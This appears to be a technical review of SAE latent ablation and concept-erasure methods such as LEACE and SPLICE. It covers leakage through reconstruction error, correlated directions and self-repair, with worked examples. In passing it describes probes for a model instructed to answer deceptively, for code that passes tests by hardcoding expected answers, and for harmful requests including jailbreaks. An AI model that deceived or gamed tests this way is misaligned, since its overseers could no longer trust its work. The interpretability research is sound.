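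Tiwari and colleagues give the clearest measurements of how a probe's signal divides between the SAE's latents and its reconstruction error. In their main study, they instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was a single direction at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The SAE had 16,384 latents, and they kept the reconstruction error when they ablated latents.

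The experiment used sets of 16 latents chosen in several ways. One set contained the latents whose directions aligned best with the probe. Another contained the latents with the largest gradients, meaning that small changes to them had the most effect on the model's answer. The "shared" set ranked highly on both measures. The activation-aware set came from a mask trained to reproduce the probe's score. The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements.

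| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 latents best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 shared latents | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 activation-aware latents | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | 100%, by construction |

Ablating the activation-aware latents flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, but it changed the probe's score by only about 40%. The rest of the score came from other latents or from the reconstruction error. Someone who checked only the answers could conclude that the ablation had removed nearly all of the truth signal. Ablating the shared latents had a fairly large effect on the answers and very little on the probe.

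An ablation can match the flip rate from ablating the whole direction without removing the same information. Ablating 54 shared latents flipped 27% of answers and ablating 96 flipped 31%, well above the 18% from ablating the direction itself, so these latents must carry other information that affects the answer. Ablating all 126 shared latents flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

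The advantage of the shared latents was smaller when the researchers ranked latents on half the statements and tested on the other half. Ablating 28 shared latents then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents that ranked highly only for the probe. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Some of this imbalance was inevitable because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with only 4% of the "False" ones.

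Tiwari and colleagues checked the SAE by comparing its reconstructions with the original activations and found an average cosine similarity of 0.89. This measures overall quality but not how much of the truth probe's score the reconstruction preserves. A second probe in the paper's appendix shows that a reconstruction can preserve little of a probe's score.

The second probe, released by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2026, reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. It detects code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. On the original activations, its margin (its score for or against hardcoding) was 3.84. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for 1.00 (26%) and the reconstruction error for 2.84 (74%).

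Ablating the latents best aligned with this probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the original activation with the same latents subtracted. Latents chosen with a trained mask gave similar results. Ablating the top 50 flipped 32.7% of predictions on the reconstruction and 2.1% on the original activation. Larger sets never flipped more than 4.5% on the original activation.

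The difference comes from the margins. Ablating every latent in the dictionary would reduce the margin only from 3.84 to about 2.84, still well on the same side of the cutoff. But inserting the reconstruction reduces the margin by 74% even with no latents ablated.

This was a side check on one probe and one SAE, and it measured the probe's predictions, not Qwen's behaviour. The probe was frozen, so a newly trained one might detect more in the reconstruction. A share of the margin also isn't necessarily the same as a share of the gap between hardcoded and correct solutions. Still, the flip rates show that this SAE gave almost no control over what the probe could detect. Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking that the reconstruction preserves a probe's signal before drawing conclusions from ablations, which seems right.

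### Attributes that reconstruction loses

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained new probes on SAE reconstructions to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the probes on new datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse than linear probes on the residual stream, which were nearly perfect on these new prompts.

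The reconstruction had therefore lost information that helps identify harmful requests. Keeping the error would restore that information. But a probe on the error alone might not do well, because identifying these requests may require both the error and the reconstruction.

The team originally trained its SAEs on general text. Training them further on chats closed about half of the gap between probes limited to a few latents and probes on the full activation. The remaining half isn't necessarily due to reconstruction error, since probes limited to a few latents also do badly when a concept is spread over many latents.

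Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this with gender. They kept only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each Pythia-70M SAE used in SHIFT, to imitate a dictionary that lacks some relevant concepts, and then reran SHIFT with these smaller SAEs. For comparison, they specialised the small SAEs by training them further on 8 million tokens of text similar to biographies, which a search tool retrieved using five example biographies. All figures are percentages on the balanced test.

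| SAEs with 4,096 latents | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| General, new head | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Specialised | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| Specialised, new head | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

With the general SAEs, accuracy was about 36 percentage points lower for male nurses and female professors than for the stereotypical groups. Specialising the SAEs reduced this difference to about 4 points. Retraining the classifier's head didn't help with the general SAEs, so the activations still held gender information that the new head could use. The most likely explanation is that the deleted latents had represented some of the gender cues, which then passed through in the error. If the edit had dropped the error, deleting those latents should have removed the cues.

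Specialising the full-sized SAEs raised accuracy in the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%, but this comparison is less reliable. The figures for the general SAEs are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who chose latents by human judgement. For the specialised SAEs, Muhamed and colleagues chose latents using balanced labels and adjusted the number of latents to get the best accuracy on profession. Some of the improvement could come from this difference in how latents were chosen. Still, Muhamed and colleagues found that the specialised SAEs activated more latents, 908 compared with 602, and that the extra latents explained variance that had previously been in the error.

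They also tried changing the training loss L to give more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

(1/t) log(average of exp(tL))

The loss is the ordinary average when t is close to zero, and the worst examples dominate it as t grows large. In a small model trained on children's stories, a very large t reduced the reconstruction error on rare words and slightly increased the average error. This could help with rare gender cues, although the SHIFT experiment used the ordinary loss.

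If the researcher already knows which concept is missing, a more direct remedy is to add it. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps part of an existing SAE fixed and adds a second encoder and decoder for chosen concepts that the SAE lacks. For gender, these concepts would need to include indirect cues as well as obvious ones.

### A separate channel for dense content

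More latents may not help if some of the missing content isn't sparse. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small dense channel to the SAE. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds one that runs in parallel with the sparse latents, compressing the activation to 24 numbers and expanding it again. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the number of latents active on a large share of tokens by up to 84%. It also improved results on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

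The dense part held a lot of information about topics. Removing it reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by subject from 98.7% to chance, while ablating 2,048 latents aligned with topics barely changed the accuracy. But removing the dense part also multiplied the language model's loss by 7.5, so it was far from selective. Removing the 24 directions with the most variance, which are geometrically almost the same as those of the dense part, multiplied the loss by only 2.8.

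A dense channel makes some of the leaked information easier to study by moving it out of the reconstruction error. Ablating sparse latents doesn't affect the channel, so any gender information in it survives, as it would in the error. However, the channel has only 24 dimensions, compared with 2,304 for the whole activation. A researcher with gender labels could test the channel with a newly trained probe and apply LEACE to it, although gender information might remain in the latents and the remaining error.

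Delisle and Tan bypass the SAE with an even smaller channel, the single dominant direction, which they remove before training and add back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested. In the models where the direction dominates, inserting the reconstruction also did up to 44% less damage. Ablating latents can't change the component along this direction, so that component needs a separate test for gender information.

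Another option is to adapt the language model to the SAE. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tune a small number of added weights so that the model works better with reconstructed activations. Dropping the error then harms the model's performance less. However, the later layers might also learn to rely more on any gender information still in the reconstruction, so the researcher would need to measure the model's use of gender again after fine-tuning.

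## Correlated directions that survive the deletion

Ablating a latent moves the activation only along that latent's decoder direction. If activations for women and men also differ along other directions, those differences remain, and a newly trained probe can detect them. They belong to the latents the researcher did not ablate or to the reconstruction error. The problem is often easier to see by comparing the directions an edit deletes with those along which the groups differ.

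### When linear information is gone

Blocking every linear probe requires equal average activations across the groups, and *LEACE* includes a proof that this is the same as requiring zero covariance between the attribute and every coordinate of the activation. Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women. For coordinate i,

Cov(h_i, z) = p(1 − p) Δh_i

where Δh_i is the difference between the two groups' averages. One coordinate with a nonzero covariance is enough for a linear probe to beat guessing.

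For an edit that multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant, the condition becomes PΔh = 0. The edit therefore has to delete the single direction that joins the two averages. With three groups, such as three languages, it has to delete at most two directions.

Deleting the selected decoder directions usually removes only the part of Δh that lies in their span, meaning the part that a weighted sum of them can reproduce. Nothing in SAE training makes the rest of Δh zero.

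Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Women and men differ on average by 3 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and the noise within each group has a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A researcher might reasonably ablate a latent that points along the first axis, since it holds 97% of the squared length of the difference. The remaining gap of 0.5 is five standard deviations on the second axis, so a fresh probe would still be right 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.8% before the ablation.

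### Zeroing, projection and LEACE

Three edits that papers describe in similar terms subtract different things.

| Edit | What it subtracts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a latent | f_i d_i, the latent's own contribution | The latent no longer contributes |
| Orthogonal projection | The activation's whole component along d_i | No probe can use that direction |
| LEACE | A multiple of Δh | Equal averages on the data used for fitting |

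When the edit keeps the reconstruction error, an ideal fresh probe can recover the attribute at least as well after a set of latents is zeroed as after their decoder directions are projected out. Zeroing changes the activation only within the span of those directions, so the probe can still use the component orthogonal to the span, which is all that projection leaves. In the two-coordinate example, zeroing a latent that points along the first axis therefore leaves a gap of at least five standard deviations.

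LEACE uses labels to find Δh. For two groups, with overall average μ and covariance matrix Σ, its formula is

h′ = h − Δh (w·(h − μ)), where w = Σ⁻¹Δh / (Δh·Σ⁻¹Δh)

The score w·(h − μ) estimates how much of the gender difference Δh an activation h contains, and the edit subtracts that much of Δh. Since w·Δh = 1, this removes the gap between the averages completely.

In the example, w is about (0.09, 1.47), so LEACE estimates how much to subtract mainly from the low-variance second axis. It then subtracts along (3, 0.5). The projection is oblique because w and (3, 0.5) point in different directions.

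An orthogonal projection along Δh also makes the averages equal, but it changes the activations more than LEACE does. With equal numbers of women and men, its mean squared change is 99% of the activations' total variance, compared with 78% for LEACE. Deleting the first axis produces a change of 98% of the variance and barely hinders a probe. *MidSteer* (2026) includes a proof that projecting out a concept's direction is the same as LEACE when the data have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Language-model activations are usually far from meeting these conditions.

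### The same latents, removed in different ways

*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of removing the same latents from document embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. The goal was to remove a document's language or source without using labels for either.

The main corpus has summaries of 2,784 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, each in German, French and Italian. A second corpus has 7,506 summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. An SAE with 3,072 latents was trained on the 384-dimensional embeddings, which were also sorted into clusters by similarity. The 32 latents whose firing was most informative about the clusters were then selected.

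The researchers gave LEACE either the 32 latents' activations or the embedding's coordinates along the 32 decoder directions, h·d_i, instead of labels. They fitted each edit on half of the documents and used the other half to train and test new probes. The table gives AUCs averaged over five runs and, within each run, over the three languages or sources.

| Edit | Language, linear probe | Language, nonlinear probe | Source, linear probe | Source, nonlinear probe |
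|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Orthogonal removal of the 32 directions | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| LEACE on the latents' activations | 0.812 | 0.901 | 0.862 | 0.896 |
| LEACE on coordinates along the directions | 0.616 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.797 |
| LEACE on coordinates, 32 random latents | 0.630 | 0.842 | 0.742 | 0.814 |
| LEACE on coordinates, 32 random directions | 0.819 | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.916 |
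| Matched PCA | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| LEACE on true labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.615 | 0.880 |

Orthogonal removal had almost no effect on the probes, even though it deleted 32 directions and two would have been enough. But it improved search across languages. The same decision in another language was among the ten nearest documents 49% of the time before the edit and 89% afterwards.

The likely explanation is the same as in the two-coordinate example. Search compares whole vectors, so large differences between languages dominate it, while a probe can give a large weight to a small but consistent difference. Orthogonal removal apparently deleted much of the large difference and left a small one. Anyone who checked only the search results would have thought the edit mostly worked.

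LEACE with true labels did best against linear probes, but a nonlinear probe could still detect language with an AUC of 0.923. LEACE deletes only two of the 384 dimensions, and a nonlinear probe can use patterns in the other 382 that don't show up in the class averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports a larger gap between linear and nonlinear probes for face images, across 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE, linear probes had average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, and nonlinear probes had 0.86 to 0.90.

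The linear AUC of 0.577 is above chance because the guarantee covers only the documents used for fitting. In those documents, the covariance with the labels fell to a few millionths of its original size. The covariance is slightly different in the other documents, so some of it remains.

### Why the deleted subspace mattered more than the latents

With the same 32 latents, the linear AUC for language was 0.998, 0.812 or 0.616, depending only on the edit. Changing the latents made much less difference. Random latents from the SAE gave 0.630. Latents chosen using the true language labels gave 0.616, and latents chosen without labels from the same SAEs gave 0.617.

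LEACE on coordinates does much better than orthogonal removal because it deletes different directions. To make the edited embedding uncorrelated with h·d_i, it has to delete Σd_i, the vector of covariances between each embedding coordinate and h·d_i. If language shifts the embedding along both d_i and another direction, the coordinates along those two directions are correlated across documents, so Σd_i includes part of the other direction.

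Suppose the two-coordinate example has equal numbers of women and men, and let d be the first axis, (1, 0). Then Σd is (3.25, 0.375), which tilts towards the true difference of (3, 0.5). Deleting d leaves a gap of five standard deviations, while deleting Σd leaves a gap of only 1.0, for an AUC of 0.76. The noise on the first axis also contributes to Σd, so Σd doesn't align exactly with the true difference.

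Kiepura and colleagues confirmed this explanation by deleting the vectors Σd_i with an ordinary orthogonal projection, which again gave linear AUCs of 0.616 and 0.727. A theorem in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains the match. If two projections delete the same subspace, a linear classifier retrained on either result makes the same predictions, provided its training doesn't penalize large weights. The probes here were trained with such a penalty, so the theorem didn't guarantee a perfect match.

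LEACE on the latents' activations deleted another set of directions and left an AUC of 0.812. One possible reason is that a latent may fire on only a small share of documents, so its covariance with the embedding partly reflects what is peculiar to those documents, such as their topic.

The control with random latents was a weak test of selection because few latents were eligible. The researchers considered only latents that fired on between 2% and 98% of documents, which left 76 to 93 in the language SAEs they counted. A random 32 would include, on average, more than a third of the latents chosen by informed selection. When they allowed 64 active latents per document instead of 32, about 1,480 were eligible, and ablating random latents left an AUC 0.063 higher than ablating the informed selection. So choosing the right latents may matter more in larger pools, which are typical of language-model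 SAEs.

The SAE contributed something, since deleting 32 random directions instead gave a much worse AUC of 0.819. Deleting enough random directions to match the SAE-based edit's overall change to the embeddings only improved this to 0.781. But an SAE wasn't necessary. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and deleting the top 22 or 23 of them changed the embeddings by the same amount and left a linear AUC of 0.600. Search was slightly worse with PCA, which put the right decision in the top ten 88% of the time, compared with 91% for the SAE-based edit and 97% for LEACE with labels.

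Deleting everything that varies with 32 coordinates can remove more than the intended attribute. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a case in which LEACE deletes the entire embedding because every part of it is at least weakly correlated with the supplied coordinates. Using fewer coordinates limits the damage, but the edit still removes correlated information whether the correlation comes from language or from something worth keeping.

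### How far the results apply to SAE ablation

Kiepura and colleagues did not include plain zeroing of latents in their comparison. If they had zeroed the same 32 latents and kept the reconstruction error, a linear probe could have ignored those latents' decoder directions and scored at least as well as after orthogonal removal, where the AUC was 0.998. This lower bound on the AUC does not apply if the edit drops the reconstruction error.

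Language was also unusually easy to remove in the Swiss corpus. The top two principal components captured 99% of the linear differences between languages, and deleting both left an AUC of 0.634. Gender probably doesn't dominate a language model's activations in this way. Source was harder to remove from the US summaries when the researchers embedded them with a different model, MiniLM. The top two components then captured only 27% of the differences between sources, and LEACE on SAE coordinates left an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.611 for LEACE with labels.

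These edits act on a finished embedding that no later layers process. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) instead applies LEACE inside a running model to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. A linear probe explained 90% of the variance in that measure before the edit, and a refitted probe explained essentially none afterward. But after one attention sub-layer, the measure was nearly as readable as it would have been without the edit.

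### Projecting along encoder or decoder directions

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether projecting out the latents' encoder directions, which determine when they fire, works better than projecting out their decoder directions. Removing a latent's encoder direction from an embedding makes the latent's input the same for every image, so it can no longer respond to gender.

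The experiment used CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space, and an SAE with 16,384 latents, 16 of which were selected for gender. Photographs of celebrities were then searched by hair colour. Gender bias was measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when the gender mix of the top 500 results matches that of the whole dataset. The experiment also measured how well the embeddings identified hair colour in the group where they did worst.

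The table gives results for latents selected by how much their inputs differed between women and men. "Zeroing" subtracts the latents' contributions and keeps the reconstruction error. The last row combines the 16 encoder directions into one, using the weights of a gender classifier.

| Edit | Gender bias in results | Hair colour, worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing | 0.061 | 0.528 |
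| Projecting out decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projecting out encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Projecting out one combined encoder direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Projecting out the encoder directions reduced bias the most, but made hair colour much harder to identify. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the latents represent mixtures such as "human and male" or "human and female", so deleting them also deletes human features such as hair. The combined direction is roughly the difference between the male and female latents, so the human part cancels. It preserved hair colour but removed less of the bias.

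Zeroing did worse than encoder projection on both measures. When the researchers selected latents with a linear probe instead, zeroing raised the bias to 0.260, more than twice the level with no edit, while encoder projection lowered it to 0.056. The selection method affected the results here, unlike in the document experiment.

This is good evidence that the edit affects behaviour, but it doesn't measure leakage, because the researchers did not train new gender probes on the edited embeddings.

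Encoder directions are also not guaranteed to contain Δh. In the two-coordinate example, the best linear probe uses the direction (3, 50), and a good encoder might too. Projecting out that direction leaves a gap of 3.0 standard deviations, because most of the difference on the first axis remains.

### When legitimate content predicts the attribute

Every decision in the Swiss corpus appears in all three languages, so a decision's content does not predict its language. Gender is rarely so easy to separate from content. If most nurses in the data are women, the profession mentioned in a biography predicts gender even after an edit has removed every name and pronoun cue.

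*Erasing the Wrong Thing* separates this kind of inference from leakage in the stricter sense, which is what the activations reveal about gender among people of the same profession. With two professions, let β be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. Someone who knows only the profession can predict gender with an AUC of

1/2 + |β|/2

If 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and the rest are professors, predicting gender from profession alone gives an AUC of 0.80. A gender probe with the same AUC on this data might therefore be detecting only profession. But a score of 0.80 or less doesn't prove this, since the probe could be detecting profession badly and gender cues well.

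A stricter goal is to make gender unreadable overall while keeping profession readable and adding no gender differences within each profession. The paper includes a proof that no linear score can meet all three conditions when gender and profession are correlated. Suppose a score averages s₁ for nurses and s₀ for professors, regardless of gender. Women's average then exceeds men's by β(s₁ − s₀). Making gender unreadable overall requires this gap to be zero, so the edit must either remove the profession signal or introduce a gender difference within professions that cancels the gap.

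For example, suppose the score averages 3 for nurses and 0 for professors, with a standard deviation of 1. In the 80–20 data, women then average 2.4 and men 0.6. Lowering every woman's score by 1.8 would equalize these averages, but it would also lower the average for female nurses to 1.2, much closer to the male professors' average of 0. If the data contain equal numbers of women and men, the AUC for telling nurses from professors would fall from 0.98 to 0.87. Within each profession, the score was unrelated to gender before the edit, but afterward it would separate women from men with an AUC of 0.90.

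*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe's AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, as predicted. A nonlinear probe's AUC fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897.

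Even so, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because a probe that was not given the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

The original LEACE experiments on biographies show a related effect. Before erasure, the rate at which a classifier recognised members of a profession typically differed by 0.198 between women and men. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the edited embeddings raised it to 0.158. Erasure gives women and men the same average embedding over all biographies, but their averages can still differ within each profession, and the refitted classifier could use those differences.

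### When to remove the proxy

Removing content that predicts the attribute makes sense when the attribute shouldn't affect the comparison. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), Fan, Tian and colleagues used labels to erase source or language from document embeddings, and measures of similarity and clustering improved. People searching for documents on the same subject usually don't want results grouped by publisher, even if some publishers favour certain subjects.

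Removing the correlated directions can also make sense when a decision must have the same average outcome for each group. Equal group averages in the representation guarantee this for the raw scores of every linear classifier, but not for the share of people above a cutoff. An employer might want equal average outcomes if the link between gender and profession results from past discrimination. Meeting that goal then directly makes professions harder to recognize, at least for linear classifiers.

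If the aim is only to stop a profession classifier from using gender beyond what profession implies, removing the proxy is a mistake. SHIFT avoids this by asking people to keep latents relevant to profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* instead changes LEACE to remove the difference between group averages within each task category. On the X-rays, this raised the linear AUC for pneumothorax from 0.731 to 0.865 and left tubes about as detectable within each diagnosis, at 0.767. The modified method needs labels for both the task and the attribute, and enough examples of every combination. The benefit came mainly from strongly correlated pairs, and in the face images it disappeared when the correlation was weak.

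Sometimes the legitimate content is about gender. "Waitress" refers to a woman by definition, while "nurse" only suggests one. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE, an edit that makes a chosen attribute linearly unreadable, as LEACE does, but preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label. They applied both edits to the last layer of Llama models to remove stereotypes and keep factual gender, then measured how each affected the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word.

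In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied these odds by 4.0, and a one-unit increase in its factual score multiplied them by 19.0. LEACE reduced these multipliers to 0.9 and 7.7, and SPLICE reduced them to 0.8 and 13.4, where 1 means no effect. SPLICE therefore kept more of the factual information for about the same reduction in stereotyping. In the two Llama 2 models, however, SPLICE raised the factual effect well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour.

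The advantage also depends on leaving the rest of the model unchanged. LEACE and SPLICE delete the same subspace, so by the theorem on retrained classifiers, a linear classifier retrained without a weight penalty would perform identically after either edit. In the X-ray experiments, the results of retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between LEACE and an edit with the same two constraints as SPLICE.

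## How later layers recover the attribute

When a researcher ablates a latent during a forward pass, the later layers still process whatever information remains. An attribute that a linear probe cannot detect at the edited layer may be easy to decode a few layers later, as happened in the astronomy model after a LEACE edit.

Later layers can recover an attribute only from information that the edit left behind. If the edit covers the residual stream at every token position, every later activation is a function of the edited stream, so the best possible probe on a later layer can do no better than the best possible probe on the whole edited stream. Real probes are much weaker. Many are linear and read one position at a time, so they miss information that attention and nonlinear layers can combine. In this case, apparent recovery is leakage that the probes at the edited layer missed. If the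 edit covers only some positions or components, later layers can also use the parts it didn't change.

### Four routes

Attention can copy the attribute from unedited positions. In a biography that begins "Alison is a nurse", the activation at "Alison" encodes gender, which attention can copy to the final token. Editing only the final token may therefore remove the attribute for just one layer. Later layers can also recover the attribute when the edit covers a single component, such as one feed-forward block, because the residual stream still contains what the other components added.

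During text generation, models store the attention keys and values each layer computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the researcher turns on the ablation only after the model has processed the prompt, later layers still attend to stored values from the unedited prompt, which can carry the removed attribute.

Later layers can also recompute the attribute from correlated words. An edit might remove the output of a general gender latent but leave "Alison" or "husband" recognisable, and a later feed-forward block can use those words to add the female direction again. Recomputation can also make nonlinear information linearly readable. In the earlier case, all the men are at 0 along some direction and the women are split evenly between +1 and −1. If one neuron computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x), their sum is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman, so a linear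 probe one layer later would be right every time. LEACE's guarantee covers only the layer where the researcher applies it.

Normalisation is the third route. Most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before each block, so an ablation that shortens the vector makes everything left in it larger after the division. If the stream has length 10 and the ablated latent contributed 3 at right angles to the rest, the length falls to 9.5 and every other component grows by about 5%. A leftover gender gap of 2.0 becomes 2.1. The spread within each group grows too, so a probe's AUC hardly changes.

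Normalisation can occasionally also make equal group averages differ. In the example with women at +1 and −1 and men at 0, suppose everyone also has the value 1 on a second coordinate. Dividing by length leaves the men at 1 on that coordinate but moves the women to 0.71. The effect would usually be far smaller in a vector with thousands of dimensions.

In the last route, other components change their output after the ablation and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this compensation "self-repair" but disagree about what it is.

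### The first evidence of self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the logit fell.

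Ablating a layer should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since the ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. When attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes.

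This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate for ablation. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features come back in the same way as logits, which is what matters for attribute removal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined

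self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very noisy. On some tokens the ablation even raised the correct logit.

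Part of the effect came from normalisation, which made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication only. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss and the logit falls by only 0.21.

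The 2% increase has a large effect in the head example because it applies to the whole logit, which is 30 times the head's contribution. It matters much less for a removed attribute, where a leftover gender gap of 2.0 would grow only to 2.04. Normalisation can therefore hide an ablation's effect on the output without restoring much information about the attribute.

The choice of ablation affects the size of this distortion. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation factor fell on every token after zero ablation, on 99% after mean ablation and on 91% when the head's output was replaced with one from another text. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

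They also found feed-forward neurons that cancel part of what earlier components add. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds with −0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation. In Llama-7B, the most important one offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the important neurons varied between texts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens, so a list of compensating neurons from one set of texts may not help much with another.

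### Opposition before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components already counteract the ablated one in the intact model. On their account, ablation only removes what these components were counteracting, and they do not react to the damage at all.

The experiment used models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Setting the core to its values on the partner statement reduced the models' preference for the correct answer by 53% to 57%.

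A full deletion tests only one strength of the core's signal, so they set it to several. At a dose λ of 1, the core has its ordinary value. At 0 it is midway between its values for the two statements, and at −1 it has the partner's value. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct answer at each dose. For most of them the result was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

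Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the part that varies with the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. It contributes own + γ when the core is intact and own when the core's signal is removed. This increase looks like compensation, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. If a component switched on only after most of the signal was gone, its response should be curved rather than straight.

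Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar effect in ordinary text without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, mostly early in the network. Either a linear response with a positive intercept or a real backup mechanism could produce this result.

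The case for standing opposition is fairly strong within the narrow setting that Ahmad and colleagues tested. They studied one task and one answer position, and they chose later components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The response looked straight over a short range, as many smooth curves do, but it leveled off at more extreme doses.

They also re-examined GPT-2 Small on a task in which the model has to name the right person in a sentence, where researchers had earlier reported backup heads. Of the ten heads that the edit could reach, seven followed the line, all of them counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained.

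In the audit, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 30%, because deleting a head's output often shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping a neuron's value for the one it takes on a similar statement doesn't necessarily do so.

### What each account predicts for a removed attribute

The two accounts can predict the same change in output from an ablation but different amounts of leakage. Suppose a gender latent adds 3.0 to the log-odds that the model writes "she" instead of "he". Under the first account, a later neuron always cancels half of the latent's contribution. Under the second, a backup neuron is inactive until the latent's contribution falls below 1.0, and then adds 1.5 based on the person's name. The table gives the combined effect on the log-odds.

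| Share of the latent kept | Standing opposition | Backup from the name |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.5 |

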